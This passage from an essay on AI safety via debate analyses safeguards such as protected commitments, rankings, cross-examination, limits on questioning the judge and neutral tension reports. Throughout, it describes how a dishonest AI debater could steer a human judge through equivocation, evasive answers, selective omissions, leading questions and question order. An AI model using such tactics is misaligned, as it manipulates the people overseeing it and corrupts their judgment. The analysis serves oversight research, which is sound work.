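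Psychologists have studied something close to a core commitment. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) define "protected values" as those that people refuse to trade off against others, especially against money. They suggest that these values express absolute rules about actions rather than their consequences, which describes d well. Lim and Baron found such values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and the values didn't seem to result from posturing.

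People who hold core commitments haven't necessarily thought them through. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000), 50 students considered 13 actions, such as cutting down all the trees in an old forest, or removing dying patients' organs without consent. On average, they called 57% of the actions unacceptable no matter how great the benefits. Leshner then asked them to think of benefits that would change their minds. The students came up with some for about half of the actions they had ruled out, but withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

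In a later experiment with 63 people, some participants looked for exceptions to half of the items. The share of these items that they protected fell from 48% to 34%, while the share for the other items went from 46% to 47%. In a third experiment, the overall effect was too small to distinguish from chance. People who stopped protecting a value may still have held it, since they had conceded only that some benefit would be large enough to justify an exception.

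Protected values also gave way when the harm was unlikely, and Baron and Leshner conclude that such values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They asked 49 people to act as regulators and decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions or make wild species extinct. Participants sometimes said the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or unacceptable even then. In 43% of those cases, they still approved it when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it in 8% when the chance of harm was one in ten.

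These results can support either side. If a person withdraws an absolute rule after a minute's thought, a veto based on it would protect a careless overstatement. But if her own examples can change her mind, a debater with better ones could presumably change it further, and she may need the protection. Organisers could deal with both problems by having the judge look for exceptions to her rules, with no debater present, before she declares any core commitments. She could then protect only the rules she still accepts, or more careful versions of them.

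Protected values may offer some defence against misleading wording. Tanner and Medin, in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing effects*, gave students environmental problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Of the 21 students with few protected values, those who read about gains chose action 69% of the time when its result was certain and 13% when it was a gamble. Among those who read about losses, the pattern reversed, to 31% and 69%. The 31 students with many protected values mostly chose action in all four conditions. But the groups were small, and people with many protected values may differ in other ways. Letting a judge declare a commitment won't necessarily make her as hard to sway as someone who already treats it as absolute.

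### Money against lives, or lives against lives

How a debater describes a conflict can determine whether a protected value seems to apply. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set something sacred against something ordinary, such as a child's life against money, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred things against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

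In one of their experiments, 228 people read about a hospital director who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, the operation would cost a million dollars that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, another boy needed the same liver. The stories also varied in how long the director thought about the decision and what he chose. The researchers used participants' answers to score their outrage from 1 to 7.

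| Choice | Director decided quickly | Director thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny's life or another boy's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People judged the director more favorably when he thought hard about a tragic choice but less favorably when the choice was taboo, even if he saved Johnny in the end. A judge who sees the health-service question as a choice between money and lives may feel that she shouldn't consider the yes side's case. She may find that a relief. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that sacred values can make decisions easier because people refuse to weigh them against anything else. But the judge would be dismissing the yes side's case without having found anything wrong with it.

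The health-service question fits both descriptions. The no side can say that the service wants to stop treating sick people to save money, and the yes side can say that lives are at stake either way. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often accept it once it is redescribed as tragic or routine. So if a judge has protected the rule "never trade a life for money", the rule may forbid the yes verdict under the no side's description but not apply under the yes side's.

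What counts as taboo also varies with a person's politics. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked political activists about buying and selling things like votes, human organs and the right to adopt orphans. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians were barely annoyed. If judges protect whatever they regard as sacred, the organisers' choice of judges will affect which commitments a debater can challenge.

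### A ranking instead of a veto

A judge can give some commitments priority without making any of them immune to revision. In 1988, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed a way to do this in belief revision theory, which studies how a person should change her beliefs when they conflict. They rank beliefs by entrenchment, where p ≤ q means that she would give up p at least as readily as q. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because she can't give up q and still hold p. When she gives up p, she keeps another belief q only if "p or q" is more entrenched than p, which is roughly a test of whether q has support independent of p. Only logical truths are completely protected, so she could still give up any value judgment.

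A debate could use a simpler version. The judge ranks her commitments and works down the list, keeping each one that is compatible with those she has already kept. The health-service judge gave up b for a, c for b and d for c, so her ranking is a, b, c, d. She keeps a, drops b because it conflicts with a, keeps c, and drops d because it conflicts with c. Her verdict is yes whichever tension comes up first. Her ranking was the same in the original example, but the order of the tensions mattered there because she applied her preferences to one tension at a time and never went back.

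The judge's four commitments can be ranked in 24 ways, and every ranking produces a verdict and a minimal repair. Nine rankings lead to yes and 15 to no. A ranking also helps a judge who cares most about commitment a, for whom a veto did nothing. Her verdict then depends on whether she ranks c above d.

Ranking commitments requires more of a judge than naming one core commitment, and she may not have a stable order of preference. If her preferences are circular, no ranking can represent them. A ranking that she can't revise also settles the verdict in advance, just as a veto does. It would be better to treat her first ranking as provisional. The debaters could argue that she should move a commitment up or down, and she would revise the ranking once, at the end, and apply it to all the tensions together. An argument about c and d could then change the verdict on its merits. The order of the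 arguments might still affect how she revises her ranking, but an early concession would no longer decide which tensions she considers.

### How a debater could get around the rule

A debater can exploit these protections most directly by influencing which commitments the judge chooses to protect. For example, the debater might tell her about patients abandoned halfway through treatment before she declares her commitments. Organisers can prevent this by collecting declarations before judges have any contact with the debaters, using neutral wording, and listing the commitments in a different random order for each judge. This is harder if the same people judge many debates, since debaters may learn what a judge tends to protect and choose their arguments to suit.

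A debater can also leave the core commitment alone and attack the ones around it. When the judge protects a, either side can steer her as easily as before. If she protects d instead, the yes side can talk her out of b and c, but she will still refuse to end the treatment because d decides the question by itself. In this example, protection either leaves the judge open to steering or makes the debate pointless.

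Real commitments are seldom that precise, so a debater can often argue about what the protected one means. The yes side might say that moving patients to a cheaper treatment isn't withdrawing treatment, or that d was never meant to cover a one-in-a-million risk to a patient. The wheat experiment suggests that the second argument could work even on people who claim to accept no risk. To limit such arguments, the judge could declare her commitment along with a few cases it must cover, such as a patient who will die without the treatment. Debaters could still propose distinctions, as long as the commitment continued to cover those cases.

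If the judge has protected two commitments, a debater can look for a case where they conflict. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) argues that taboos on weapons can lose their hold on individual decision-makers when they clash with another norm. People may not see such conflicts coming. Baron and Leshner asked participants to choose which of two government programmes to cut. In 23% of the cases where participants had protected both programmes, they said that such choices can always be avoided, compared with 12% where they had protected neither. Yet in about two-thirds of the cases with two protected programmes, they didn't think it immoral to cut either one. Organisers could check for conflicts before the debate and ask the judge which commitment comes first. Otherwise a debater can claim that the protections cancel out and offer its own way of choosing between them.

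## What can cross-examination rules catch?

Even when a commitment is protected, a debater can use a word in it in one sense early in the debate and in another later, whichever suits its argument. A fourth safeguard lets debaters question each other to prevent this. It was designed with physics problems in mind, and nobody seems to have tested it in AI debates about values, so this section only proposes applying it to them.

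### Ambiguous claims and copies of the opponent

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in which people played AI debaters. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, the other defended a wrong one, and the judge had to pick the right one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore questions, pretend not to understand them or change the subject.

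The team then made debaters focus on one small claim at a time, and found that ambiguity became a serious problem. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, but X has two readings. The first is true but doesn't imply Y, while the second implies Y but is false. The debater can claim the first reading if the opponent disputes X, then switch to the second if the opponent disputes that X implies Y. Asking which reading the debater means would settle that ambiguity, but arguments were limited to 250 characters, so there was often another ambiguity to exploit.

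For example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that there are three up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, that range does contain two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the only prime in the range is 7.

Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a copy of the debater what the debater meant by a claim. The copy dates from when the debater wrote the claim, so it doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack and can't tailor its answer. In the example, the copy answers that 5 doesn't count, and the opponent attacks the claim that the interval contains two primes. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have attacked the addition instead.

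Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. The opponent may put the same question to about ten copies of a debater, which can't communicate with each other, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. A dishonest debater must either settle the details of its argument in advance, which lets the opponent attack the weakest one, or risk having its copies contradict each other. Barnes and colleagues expect that a debater trying to beat the rule would probably give evasive answers. But a debater that refuses to say whether a claim is true will find it hard to rely on that claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal.

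The team reports that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gives no success rates. People can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as returning to the earlier point in the debate and replaying it with the answer fixed. Later experiments add little evidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for instance, the debaters made their statements simultaneously and didn't question each other.

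The theoretical support is stronger. In a protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), one debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses a similar idea to reduce how much the judge must check. These proofs assume that a wrong answer contains a step the judge can recognise as wrong. A debate about values may contain no such step. The health-service example contained none, so cross-examination between the debaters would not by itself change any of its six verdicts.

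### Questions for a dispute about values

Cross-examination could still expose a debater that changes what it means by a term. Suppose the yes side wants to narrow the rule against withdrawing treatment (d), and argues that the service may end the treatment because the patients will still receive good care. The no side asks a copy of the yes debater whether "good care" would keep the patients alive as long as the present treatment does. If the copy says yes, the no side can demand evidence that an equally effective treatment exists at a lower price. If it says no, the no side can reply that the patients would die sooner, which d was meant to prevent. Without this question, the yes side could let the judge imagine a life-saving treatment when she worries about the patients and comfort care when she worries about the budget.

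Debaters could also ask whether a principle holds in a case where it hurts the side that proposed it. Suppose the no side argues that a health service must finish what it has begun. The yes side asks whether the service would have to continue a vaccination programme if stopping it would pay for urgent treatment of people who are already ill. If the no side says the service must continue, it has accepted a rule that can leave people in immediate danger without help, and it can no longer easily argue that those people have first claim to help (b). If it says the service may stop, its principle isn't about finishing what has begun, and it has to find a better one.

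This question would catch principles that a debater has invented for the debate, but not a debater that accepts every awkward consequence of its principle. Accepting them is easy for an AI system because it doesn't have to live by the principle. The test case can also influence the judge, as the transplant case did in the experiments by Horne and colleagues. A debater could choose a case for that effect while claiming only to test its opponent, so the rule about arguing both resolutions should also cover test cases.

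A cross-examiner can also ask about tensions in a debater's position that the debater has left out. Suppose the no side wants the judge to keep b and has raised only the tension between b and saving the most lives (c). If asked what else conflicts with b, an honest copy would mention the equality of lives (a). The yes side can win only if the judge sees the tension between a and b before the one between b and c, so debaters should have to answer this question before she responds to any tension.

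A debater that answers "none" takes a risk, because its opponent may produce an example. A debater could instead hide a serious tension in a list of thirty trivial ones, so it would be better to ask for the most damaging one. Judges should not treat an honest answer as a defeat. When a judge's commitments conflict, every verdict leaves at least one of them unsatisfied, and if debaters lose for admitting this, they will learn to deny it.

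Finally, a debater could ask whether its opponent would accept the same argument if it favoured the other side. Suppose the yes side says that the judge should discount her sympathy for the current patients because she can picture them. The no side asks whether she should also discount her sympathy for a particular child whom prevention would save. The yes side will probably agree, whatever it would really have argued. Organisers could test this by giving the argument to a copy of the debater made before anyone assigned it a side, or to a copy arguing for the opposite verdict. If copies defend the argument only when it helps them, the judge has a reason to be suspicious. The argument may still be sound, since a debater that picks arguments purely to win will sometimes pick a good one.

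Letting debaters choose which answers to show the judge can make an honest opponent look inconsistent. If each copy of a dishonest debater has a 20% chance of contradicting the main argument, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, which helps expose it. But if an honest debater's copies misread a hard question 5% of the time, the same procedure will make it look inconsistent in 40% of cases. Value questions have many borderline cases on which copies could reasonably differ, so showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer.

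A contradiction also proves less when the debate is about values. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so clear evidence that one has lied should settle the debate. In a debate about values, both debaters may be telling the truth while trying to steer the judge. Catching one in a contradiction discredits the argument it was making, but doesn't show that the opposite verdict fits the judge's values better.

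### Leading questions to the judge

Debaters might also want to question the judge to learn what she accepts. The yes side could ask her whether anyone's life is worth more than anyone else's, whether she would let two people die to save one, and whether public money should go where it does the most good. The no side could ask whether a doctor may walk away halfway through an operation, and whether a sick person should be able to rely on a promise. Even if she answered each question honestly, her answers could still seem to commit her to whichever verdict the questioner wanted.

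In a scene from the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*, a civil servant shows how to get opposite poll results on national service by asking different questions first. The polling company Ipsos tested this in February 2024 by asking about half of a sample of 2,158 British adults one set of questions and the rest the other set (*Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*). Brody's *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (2024) reproduces the results.

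| Subjects of the first four questions | For national service | Unsure | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment, teenage crime, school discipline, authority | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| War, weapons, teaching young people to kill, forcing people to take up arms | 34% | 18% | 48% |

Support differed by 11 points between the two groups. In both groups, more than half of the people said yes to each of the first four questions. In one group, 81% were worried about teenage crime, and in the other, 79% thought it wrong to force people to take up arms. If the two groups were alike, at least 60% of people would hold both views. So each set of questions seems to have drawn on views that many people hold, much as a debater draws on a judge's commitments.

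The earlier questions may not explain the whole gap, because Ipsos also changed the last one, asking the first group whether they would favour bringing back national service and the second whether they would oppose it. When YouGov asked about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights, leading wording alone changed the results by 18 points in one direction and 13 in the other, compared with a neutral question. These polls used fixed questions, though, while an AI debater could choose each question based on the judge's last answer.

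The order of questions can change people's answers even when the wording is neutral. In a poll that Brody describes, 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 60% did when asked about him after his vice-president, Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 57% when he came second. People seem to have adjusted their second answer to match their first. The gap between the two men was 18 points when comparing first answers, but only 7 or 8 points between the two answers in either order. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) cites a larger effect from 1950, in which 36% of people accepted communist reporters when that question came first and 73% when it came second. Rewording the questions is therefore not enough if a debater can still choose their order.

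### What courts do

Courts have long experience with leading questions, which suggest their own answers. In US federal courts, these questions are governed by Rule 611 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, printed with official notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2010). Lawyers should not normally ask leading questions of witnesses they have called themselves, with exceptions such as for children, hostile witnesses and preliminary matters that nobody disputes. They may ordinarily ask leading questions when cross-examining the other side's witnesses.

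The law makes this distinction because it assumes that a witness under cross-examination is less open to suggestion, according to *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*. That assumption is sometimes false when the witness and the cross-examining lawyer are on the same side, as when a patient suing a doctor calls that doctor as a witness and the doctor's own lawyer cross-examines. The committee that drafted the rule added the word "ordinarily" so that courts could forbid leading questions in such cases, which it described as cross-examination "in form only".

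By this reasoning, AI debaters should be free to ask each other leading questions, because they are opponents. But the judge isn't defending either answer, and she may be working out what she thinks as she replies, so she is probably quite open to suggestion.

Courtroom rules fit AI debate imperfectly. A witness describes events that happened regardless of the lawyer's questions, so other evidence may show that a leading question distorted the account. But a judge's answer about their values may partly create the commitment it describes, so there may be nothing to check it against. Also, in court, someone other than the witness controls the questioning. In an AI debate, the judge would both answer the questions and decide the outcome, so someone else would have to referee.

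### Banning, rerouting and withdrawing

The simplest safeguard is to bar debaters from questioning the judge. She could still question them, although Khan and colleagues found that judges of factual debates were about equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Debaters would lose one way to learn what she believes, but they could work from a list of commitments she writes in advance.

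A narrower ban on leading questions would be harder to enforce. A similar restriction limits cross-examination to subjects the witness has already discussed, and the notes to Rule 611 quote a legal scholar's complaint that it causes "continual bickering" over particular questions. AI debaters that are rewarded for winning would have an incentive to argue about whether a question was leading. Even a complete ban on questions would still allow rhetorical statements. A debater could say, "Nobody decent would abandon a patient halfway through treatment," and a judge who silently agreed might feel almost as committed as if she had said so.

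Organisers could instead send questions through a neutral party. Each debater would submit its questions before the debate, so it couldn't adapt them to the judge's answers. The neutral party would reword the questions, add one that pushes the judge in the opposite direction wherever one is missing, and randomise the order separately for each judge. The neutral party would have considerable influence, however, and a language model in that role might be biased. Organisers could at least publish every question in the order in which the judge saw it, which Ipsos points out the British Polling Council requires of its members. Outsiders could then spot a slanted set of questions, but this wouldn't help the judge while she is answering them.

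The remaining option is to let the judge take back her answers. At the end of the debate, she would see everything she had conceded and could withdraw any of it without giving a reason. In the health-service example, a judge who always reconsidered her earlier losses would say yes in all six orders, so the agenda effect would fall from 100 points to zero. If only half the judges did this, it would fall to 50 points.

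Many judges might not withdraw earlier answers even when the rules allow it, since people often try to stay consistent with what they have said. Foot-in-the-door research also suggests that small concessions can make larger ones easier. Debaters could increase the pressure by reminding the judge of her answers, or urge her to withdraw only those that hurt their case. The rule would work better if she reviewed all her answers together, in random order, with no debater present. Even then, it wouldn't help a judge whose preferences are circular.

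Unlike the other two options, withdrawal also covers concessions that the judge made in response to an argument rather than a question. The best combination is probably to ban debaters from questioning her, have a neutral party ask about her commitments at the start, and let her withdraw answers at the end. Debaters could still cross-examine each other.

### What a consistent debater can still hide

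A debater can answer every question truthfully and consistently and still mislead the judge about what matters. Barnes and colleagues noticed a version of this in physics debates, where the dishonest debater often broke the problem down incorrectly and then made claims that were individually true. In September 2026, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* found more generally that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and in what order.

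Asking what a debater left out gives the judge some protection, but an omission is weak evidence of steering because every short debate leaves out most of what bears on the question. If the no side admits that it skipped the a-b tension, the judge still can't tell whether it wanted to steer her or ran out of space. To find out whether the selection changed the verdict, organisers would have to let the other side choose what to include and compare the verdicts.

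Although the copies can't communicate, they are also less independent than they appear because they had the same training. If that training taught a debater to describe its omissions in a harmless-sounding way, all ten copies will probably describe them the same way, and the judge will see no inconsistency.

*Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020, describes long arguments in which a few steps are flawed but neither debater knows which ones. Questioning a copy of a debater doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know either. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, eight of them flawed, and the opponent tries to find a flaw by repeatedly discarding a random half of the remaining steps. After ten rounds, one step is left, and the chance that it is flawed is 8 in 1,024, or less than 1%. The opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same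 about a long argument that is sound.

The yes side might present such an argument as a calculation of how many lives prevention would save, with hundreds of assumptions about age, illness and quality of life. One of these might give young people's lives more weight than the judge would accept. The debaters may not recognise this as a flaw, since whether it is one depends on her values. Organisers could limit the length of arguments or require each side to list every value judgment in its calculation. But a length limit would also exclude some sound arguments that can't be made briefly, and a list would omit any value judgments the debater hadn't noticed.

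The opponent may also have no reason to ask. Under the rule Barnes and colleagues propose, a debater questions its opponent instead of making an argument, so it will ask only if it expects the answer to help it more than an argument would. Debaters are therefore unlikely to ask questions whose answers would matter to the judge but help neither side win. In the health-service debate, for instance, neither side wants to argue against the equality of lives, so neither will ask why the other hasn't. Such a debate would have cross-examination in form only, as when the doctor answers friendly questions from his own lawyer.

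Organisers could make some questions compulsory. Asking each side the three questions about principles, omissions and symmetry would take up to 2,400 characters, or roughly 400 words, including the answers. That is a lot to add to a short debate, such as the 900-word ones Khan and colleagues ran.

Some of the questioning could also be automated. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that reads a language model's explanation of an answer, writes yes-or-no follow-up questions, and works out which replies would be consistent with the explanation. Such a system has no stake in the verdict and could check every argument for contradictions. But it bases its expected replies on the question and what the model has already said, so it is much better suited to finding contradictions than a tension that both debaters chose not to mention.

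## Can value tensions be reported without steering how they are resolved?

Under all the rules so far, the debaters tell the judge where her values conflict. A fifth safeguard uses a written report instead. The report lists the commitments that conflict in this case and the ways to resolve the conflict, without recommending any of those ways. The judge may also leave the conflict unresolved.

No one seems to have tested whether the judge of an AI debate about values can be told of tensions in their own values without being steered toward a resolution. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which economists showed people inconsistencies in their choices about money, a study of an AI monitor that warned people about manipulation, and a comparison of two ways for AI systems to settle exam questions.

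### A report for the health-service judge

The report would start with the judge's four commitments, in her own words, and then list the three tensions:

- **a and b:** Giving the current patients first claim counts their lives for more than the lives that prevention would save.
- **b and c:** Giving the current patients first claim means spending money where it saves fewer lives.
- **c and d:** Saving the most lives means withdrawing a treatment that the service has begun.

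After these come the three minimal repairs, and the option of leaving things as they are.

| Keep | Give up | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | b and d | Yes, end the treatment and fund prevention |
| a and d | b and c | No, continue the treatment |
| b and d | a and c | No, continue the treatment |
| All four | Nothing | None yet |

A closing note would tell her that she can also narrow a commitment, for instance by applying c only to new spending, or reject a tension she doesn't think is real.

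One of the six orders in the original example left the judge with only the equality of lives (a). This is easy to avoid with the report, because she can see from it that a is compatible with either c or d. If she applies her preferences to all three tensions together, as she would with a ranking, she says yes whatever order the debaters prefer, so the agenda effect falls to zero.

If a judge settles each tension as she reads it, the order of the tensions can still steer her answers. Organisers should ask her to read the whole report before answering, and should list the tensions in a different random order for each judge.

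### Verdicts that depend on a choice

Each of the three repairs keeps either c or d, and the verdict depends only on which one it keeps. The report can therefore give a conditional verdict, which is yes if the judge keeps c and no if she keeps d. She then doesn't have to choose a full repair. If she keeps d, she has to give up c, but she doesn't have to choose between a and b, because the verdict is no either way.

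A conditional verdict also gives the debaters something useful to argue about. Whether keeping c leads to yes depends partly on whether prevention would save more lives for the same money. The no side can attack that claim with evidence that the judge can check. The experiments on factual debates are a better guide to this dispute than to the choice between c and d.

Someone still has to decide what happens to the patients. If the judge leaves the conflict unresolved and the treatment continues, she has in effect voted no. Suppose that out of 100 judges, 40 keep c and favour yes, 30 keep d and favour no, and 30 leave the conflict unresolved. More judges favour yes than no, but the outcome is yes for only 40 of the 100. The no side would then gain by persuading judges that the conflict is too deep to settle. Calling the unresolved debates draws wouldn't fix this, because any debater that expected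 to lose would argue for a draw.

It would be better to ask the judge separately which of her commitments, if any, she now rejects or wants to limit, and what the service should do today. She can answer the second question even if her answer to the first is "none". The debate then has a winner, and the organisers can pass both answers on to the service's managers. If many judges say yes but still hold d, the managers might look for a compromise, such as finishing the current patients' treatment, accepting no new patients, and moving money to prevention as it becomes available. That would respect d and meet some of c's requirements, though more slowly.

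### Is a conflict of values a mistake?

Asking the two questions separately assumes that a person can act against a commitment and still reasonably hold it. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in his 1965 essay *Ethical Consistency*. When two beliefs about the world conflict, at least one is false, and someone who learns which one is false has no reason to keep believing it. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires, where the desire a person doesn't act on may survive as regret. In Greek myth, Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams thought it would not be irrational for Agamemnon to believe he acted for the best and still be horrified by what he did.

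Williams also had to answer an argument that such conflicts are plain contradictions. Applied to the health service, it runs as follows:

1. The service ought to continue the treatment.
2. The service ought to fund prevention.
3. So the service ought to do both.
4. The service can't do both, and nobody has a duty to do what they can't.

The last two steps contradict each other, but Williams thought the first two could both be true. He rejected step 3 because, in his view, two duties don't add up to a single duty to do both things.

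Ruth Barcan Marcus reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). She called a set of rules consistent if there are possible circumstances in which someone could follow all of them. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. The rules conflict when a red ace meets a black two, but they are still consistent, because the cards may be dealt so that this never happens. By that standard c and d are consistent, since a richer health service could follow both. Whether a and b are consistent depends on why the judge gives priority to people in danger in front of her. If she thinks their lives matter more, no amount of money will reconcile a and b.

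One reply is that the judge must still choose, and that continuing the treatment is also a choice. Marcus accepted that people in a dilemma have to act, but she thought dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise. A health service could do this by telling patients at the start how long it will pay for their treatment.

On Williams's view, a yes verdict doesn't show that d was wrong. The judge may think the service owes the patients an explanation and the best alternative care it can find. She still holds d when the next debate begins. If a debater had talked her out of d, it would have changed her future verdicts as well as this one.

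Still, leaving conflicts unresolved has drawbacks. If c and d clash every year, a judge who never ranks them has to choose afresh each time, and a debater can try to steer each choice. Some conflicts are also simple confusions that she would be glad to clear up. The report should therefore allow her to leave a conflict unresolved without encouraging her to do so.

### When people see their own inconsistencies

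Two experiments gave people roughly this choice, though about money and risk rather than right and wrong. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reports the first, in which 596 Cornell University students made hypothetical investments for their retirement. The students faced the same choice in several forms, such as one gamble followed by another, or a single gamble with the same overall odds. If a student's answers differed, the researchers then showed both on one screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer, both or neither. The researchers also asked about pairs of answers that already agreed, to see whether students would change them just because they were asked.

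The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later made their answers agree in 46% of the inconsistencies. They changed answers that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. When students with circular preferences could rank the options or decline to, they ranked them in 73% of cases. Students started with 22% of the inconsistencies they could have had and finished the second session with 8%.

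When students kept different answers, they explained 57% of the time that the situations really were different, and 25% of the time that some of the options were equally good. So in roughly three out of ten cases, the student dealt with the inconsistency by drawing a distinction. A report that only offered a choice of which answer to change would have left out that response.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe investment, even though their remaining options were the same. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end, and Benjamin and colleagues think some students may really have wanted to choose that way. Commitment d has a similar form, since it gives patients whose treatment has begun a claim that new patients lack. A report should not count d as an error, as a consistency rule that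 ignores history would.

It is less clear that the revised answers were better. When students changed an answer, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake and 38% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers count both replies as support for the rule of consistency. In a report on values, the second reply would be a warning sign that the procedure had partly created the preferences it was recording.

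If reconsidering brings people closer to some stable preference, their final answers in the two sessions should match more often than their first answers did. The final answers matched 72% of the time, compared with 68% for the first answers, which is a real but small improvement. Much of the gain in consistency was also lost between sessions. The average student had 1.1 sets of circular preferences at the start, 0.1 at the end of the first session, and 0.8 at the start of the second. A judge who resolves a tension between two commitments in one debate may therefore hold both again a few weeks later.

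The procedure doesn't seem to have pushed students strongly in one direction. Using their main model, the researchers found no clear change in how much risk students would accept. In a simpler analysis, risky choices became more common by about 0.4 percentage points at each stage.

The other experiment, mentioned earlier, included the sure-thing principle. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) offered 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, six rules for choosing between gambles with real prizes. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A rather than C. Participants could let a rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. About 85% accepted each rule. To catch people who would agree with anything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, which only about 10% accepted.

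Accepting a rule made little difference to behaviour. People who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and people who hadn't broke it 24% of the time. When somebody broke a rule they had accepted, a screen pointed this out in neutral language. Across all six rules, people responded as follows:

| What people did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% |
| Dropped the rule and kept their choices | 13% |
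| Left the inconsistency in place | 37% |

People were more than three times as likely to keep the rule and change their choices as to keep their choices and change the rule. In the transplant experiments by Horne and colleagues, however, people revised the principle. So nobody should assume that people trust their principles more or less than their judgments about cases, and a report should present giving up the principle and giving up the judgment as equally open options.

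In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to follow the rule. They may have made more careless mistakes or deferred more readily to a rule shown on a screen.

Both studies used gambles, which have exact odds, so a computer could find every inconsistency without interpreting anything. In a debate about values, nobody can calculate whether moving a patient to a cheaper drug counts as withdrawing treatment. The studies' participants also had no debaters urging them towards one answer.

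### How a neutral report can still push

A report that recommends nothing can still favour one side through what it includes. Suppose the health-service report leaves out the tension between a and b. Only two repairs remain. The judge can give up b and d and answer yes, or give up c alone and answer no. In the full report, every repair required giving up two commitments, but now answering no seems to require giving up only one. Nothing in the shorter report is false, and a reader couldn't know that something was missing.

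On the other hand, the tension between a and b may not be real. A lifeguard who swims to the nearer of two drowning people doesn't think the other's life is worth less. If the judge gives first claim to people in danger in front of her for a similar reason, because rescuers have to start somewhere or because the service has taken responsibility for them, then b is compatible with a. In that case the shorter report would be the accurate one, and the full report would overstate what she gives up by answering "no". Whoever writes the report has to decide what the judge means by b, and that decision changes what she appears to give up with each verdict.

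The full report also shows two repairs that lead to no and one that leads to yes. A hurried judge might count these as votes, although the number of repairs doesn't indicate how good any of them is. Grouping the repairs by verdict and putting the conditional verdict first would each help.

Wording can also steer the judge. "Give up" sounds like a defeat, "limit" sounds reasonable, and calling two commitments inconsistent suggests that somebody ought to fix them. The report could describe d as a promise to patients or as an attachment to past spending. It is safest to state the commitments in the judge's own words, but describing the tensions requires new sentences. Tetlock's work on taboo trade-offs suggests that people can react very differently to the same decision when it is framed as "money against lives" rather than "lives against lives". Organisers could ask both debaters to approve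 each sentence, and print two versions of any they can't agree on.

The pairs of matching answers in the Cornell experiment suggest another check. A report could include a few pairs of commitments that clearly don't conflict, and ask the judge about them in the same way as the others. If she gives up commitments from those pairs too, she is reacting to the format. The Cornell result doesn't show that she would pass this test, because the screen correctly told students that their two answers agreed and never reported a conflict that wasn't there.

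### Too many tensions

The judge in the example has four commitments, which make six pairs. A real person has far more. Twenty commitments make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and considering them all at 30 seconds each would take a judge 95 minutes. Checking for tensions that appear only among three commitments together adds 1,140 combinations. The number of possible repairs can grow even faster. If the 20 commitments form ten separate conflicting pairs, and the judge can settle each pair in two ways, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal repairs.

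A language model could do the checking, but small error rates matter when there are this many pairs. Suppose six of the 190 pairs really conflict, and the model finds all six but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 184. The report would contain about nine false tensions along with the six real ones. A judge who took them all seriously might weaken several commitments for no reason. A stricter model would flag fewer false tensions but probably miss some real ones, and the earlier example shows that a single omission can change how the verdicts look.

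With conditional verdicts, the report only has to describe tensions that affect the answer. If nine of the ten conflicting pairs make no difference to whether the service should end the treatment, the judge only needs to read about the tenth. Whoever decides which pairs make a difference could still steer the judge. Organisers could set the test for inclusion before anyone knows which side it will help, and let the judge and both debaters see the full list.

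### Who should write the report?

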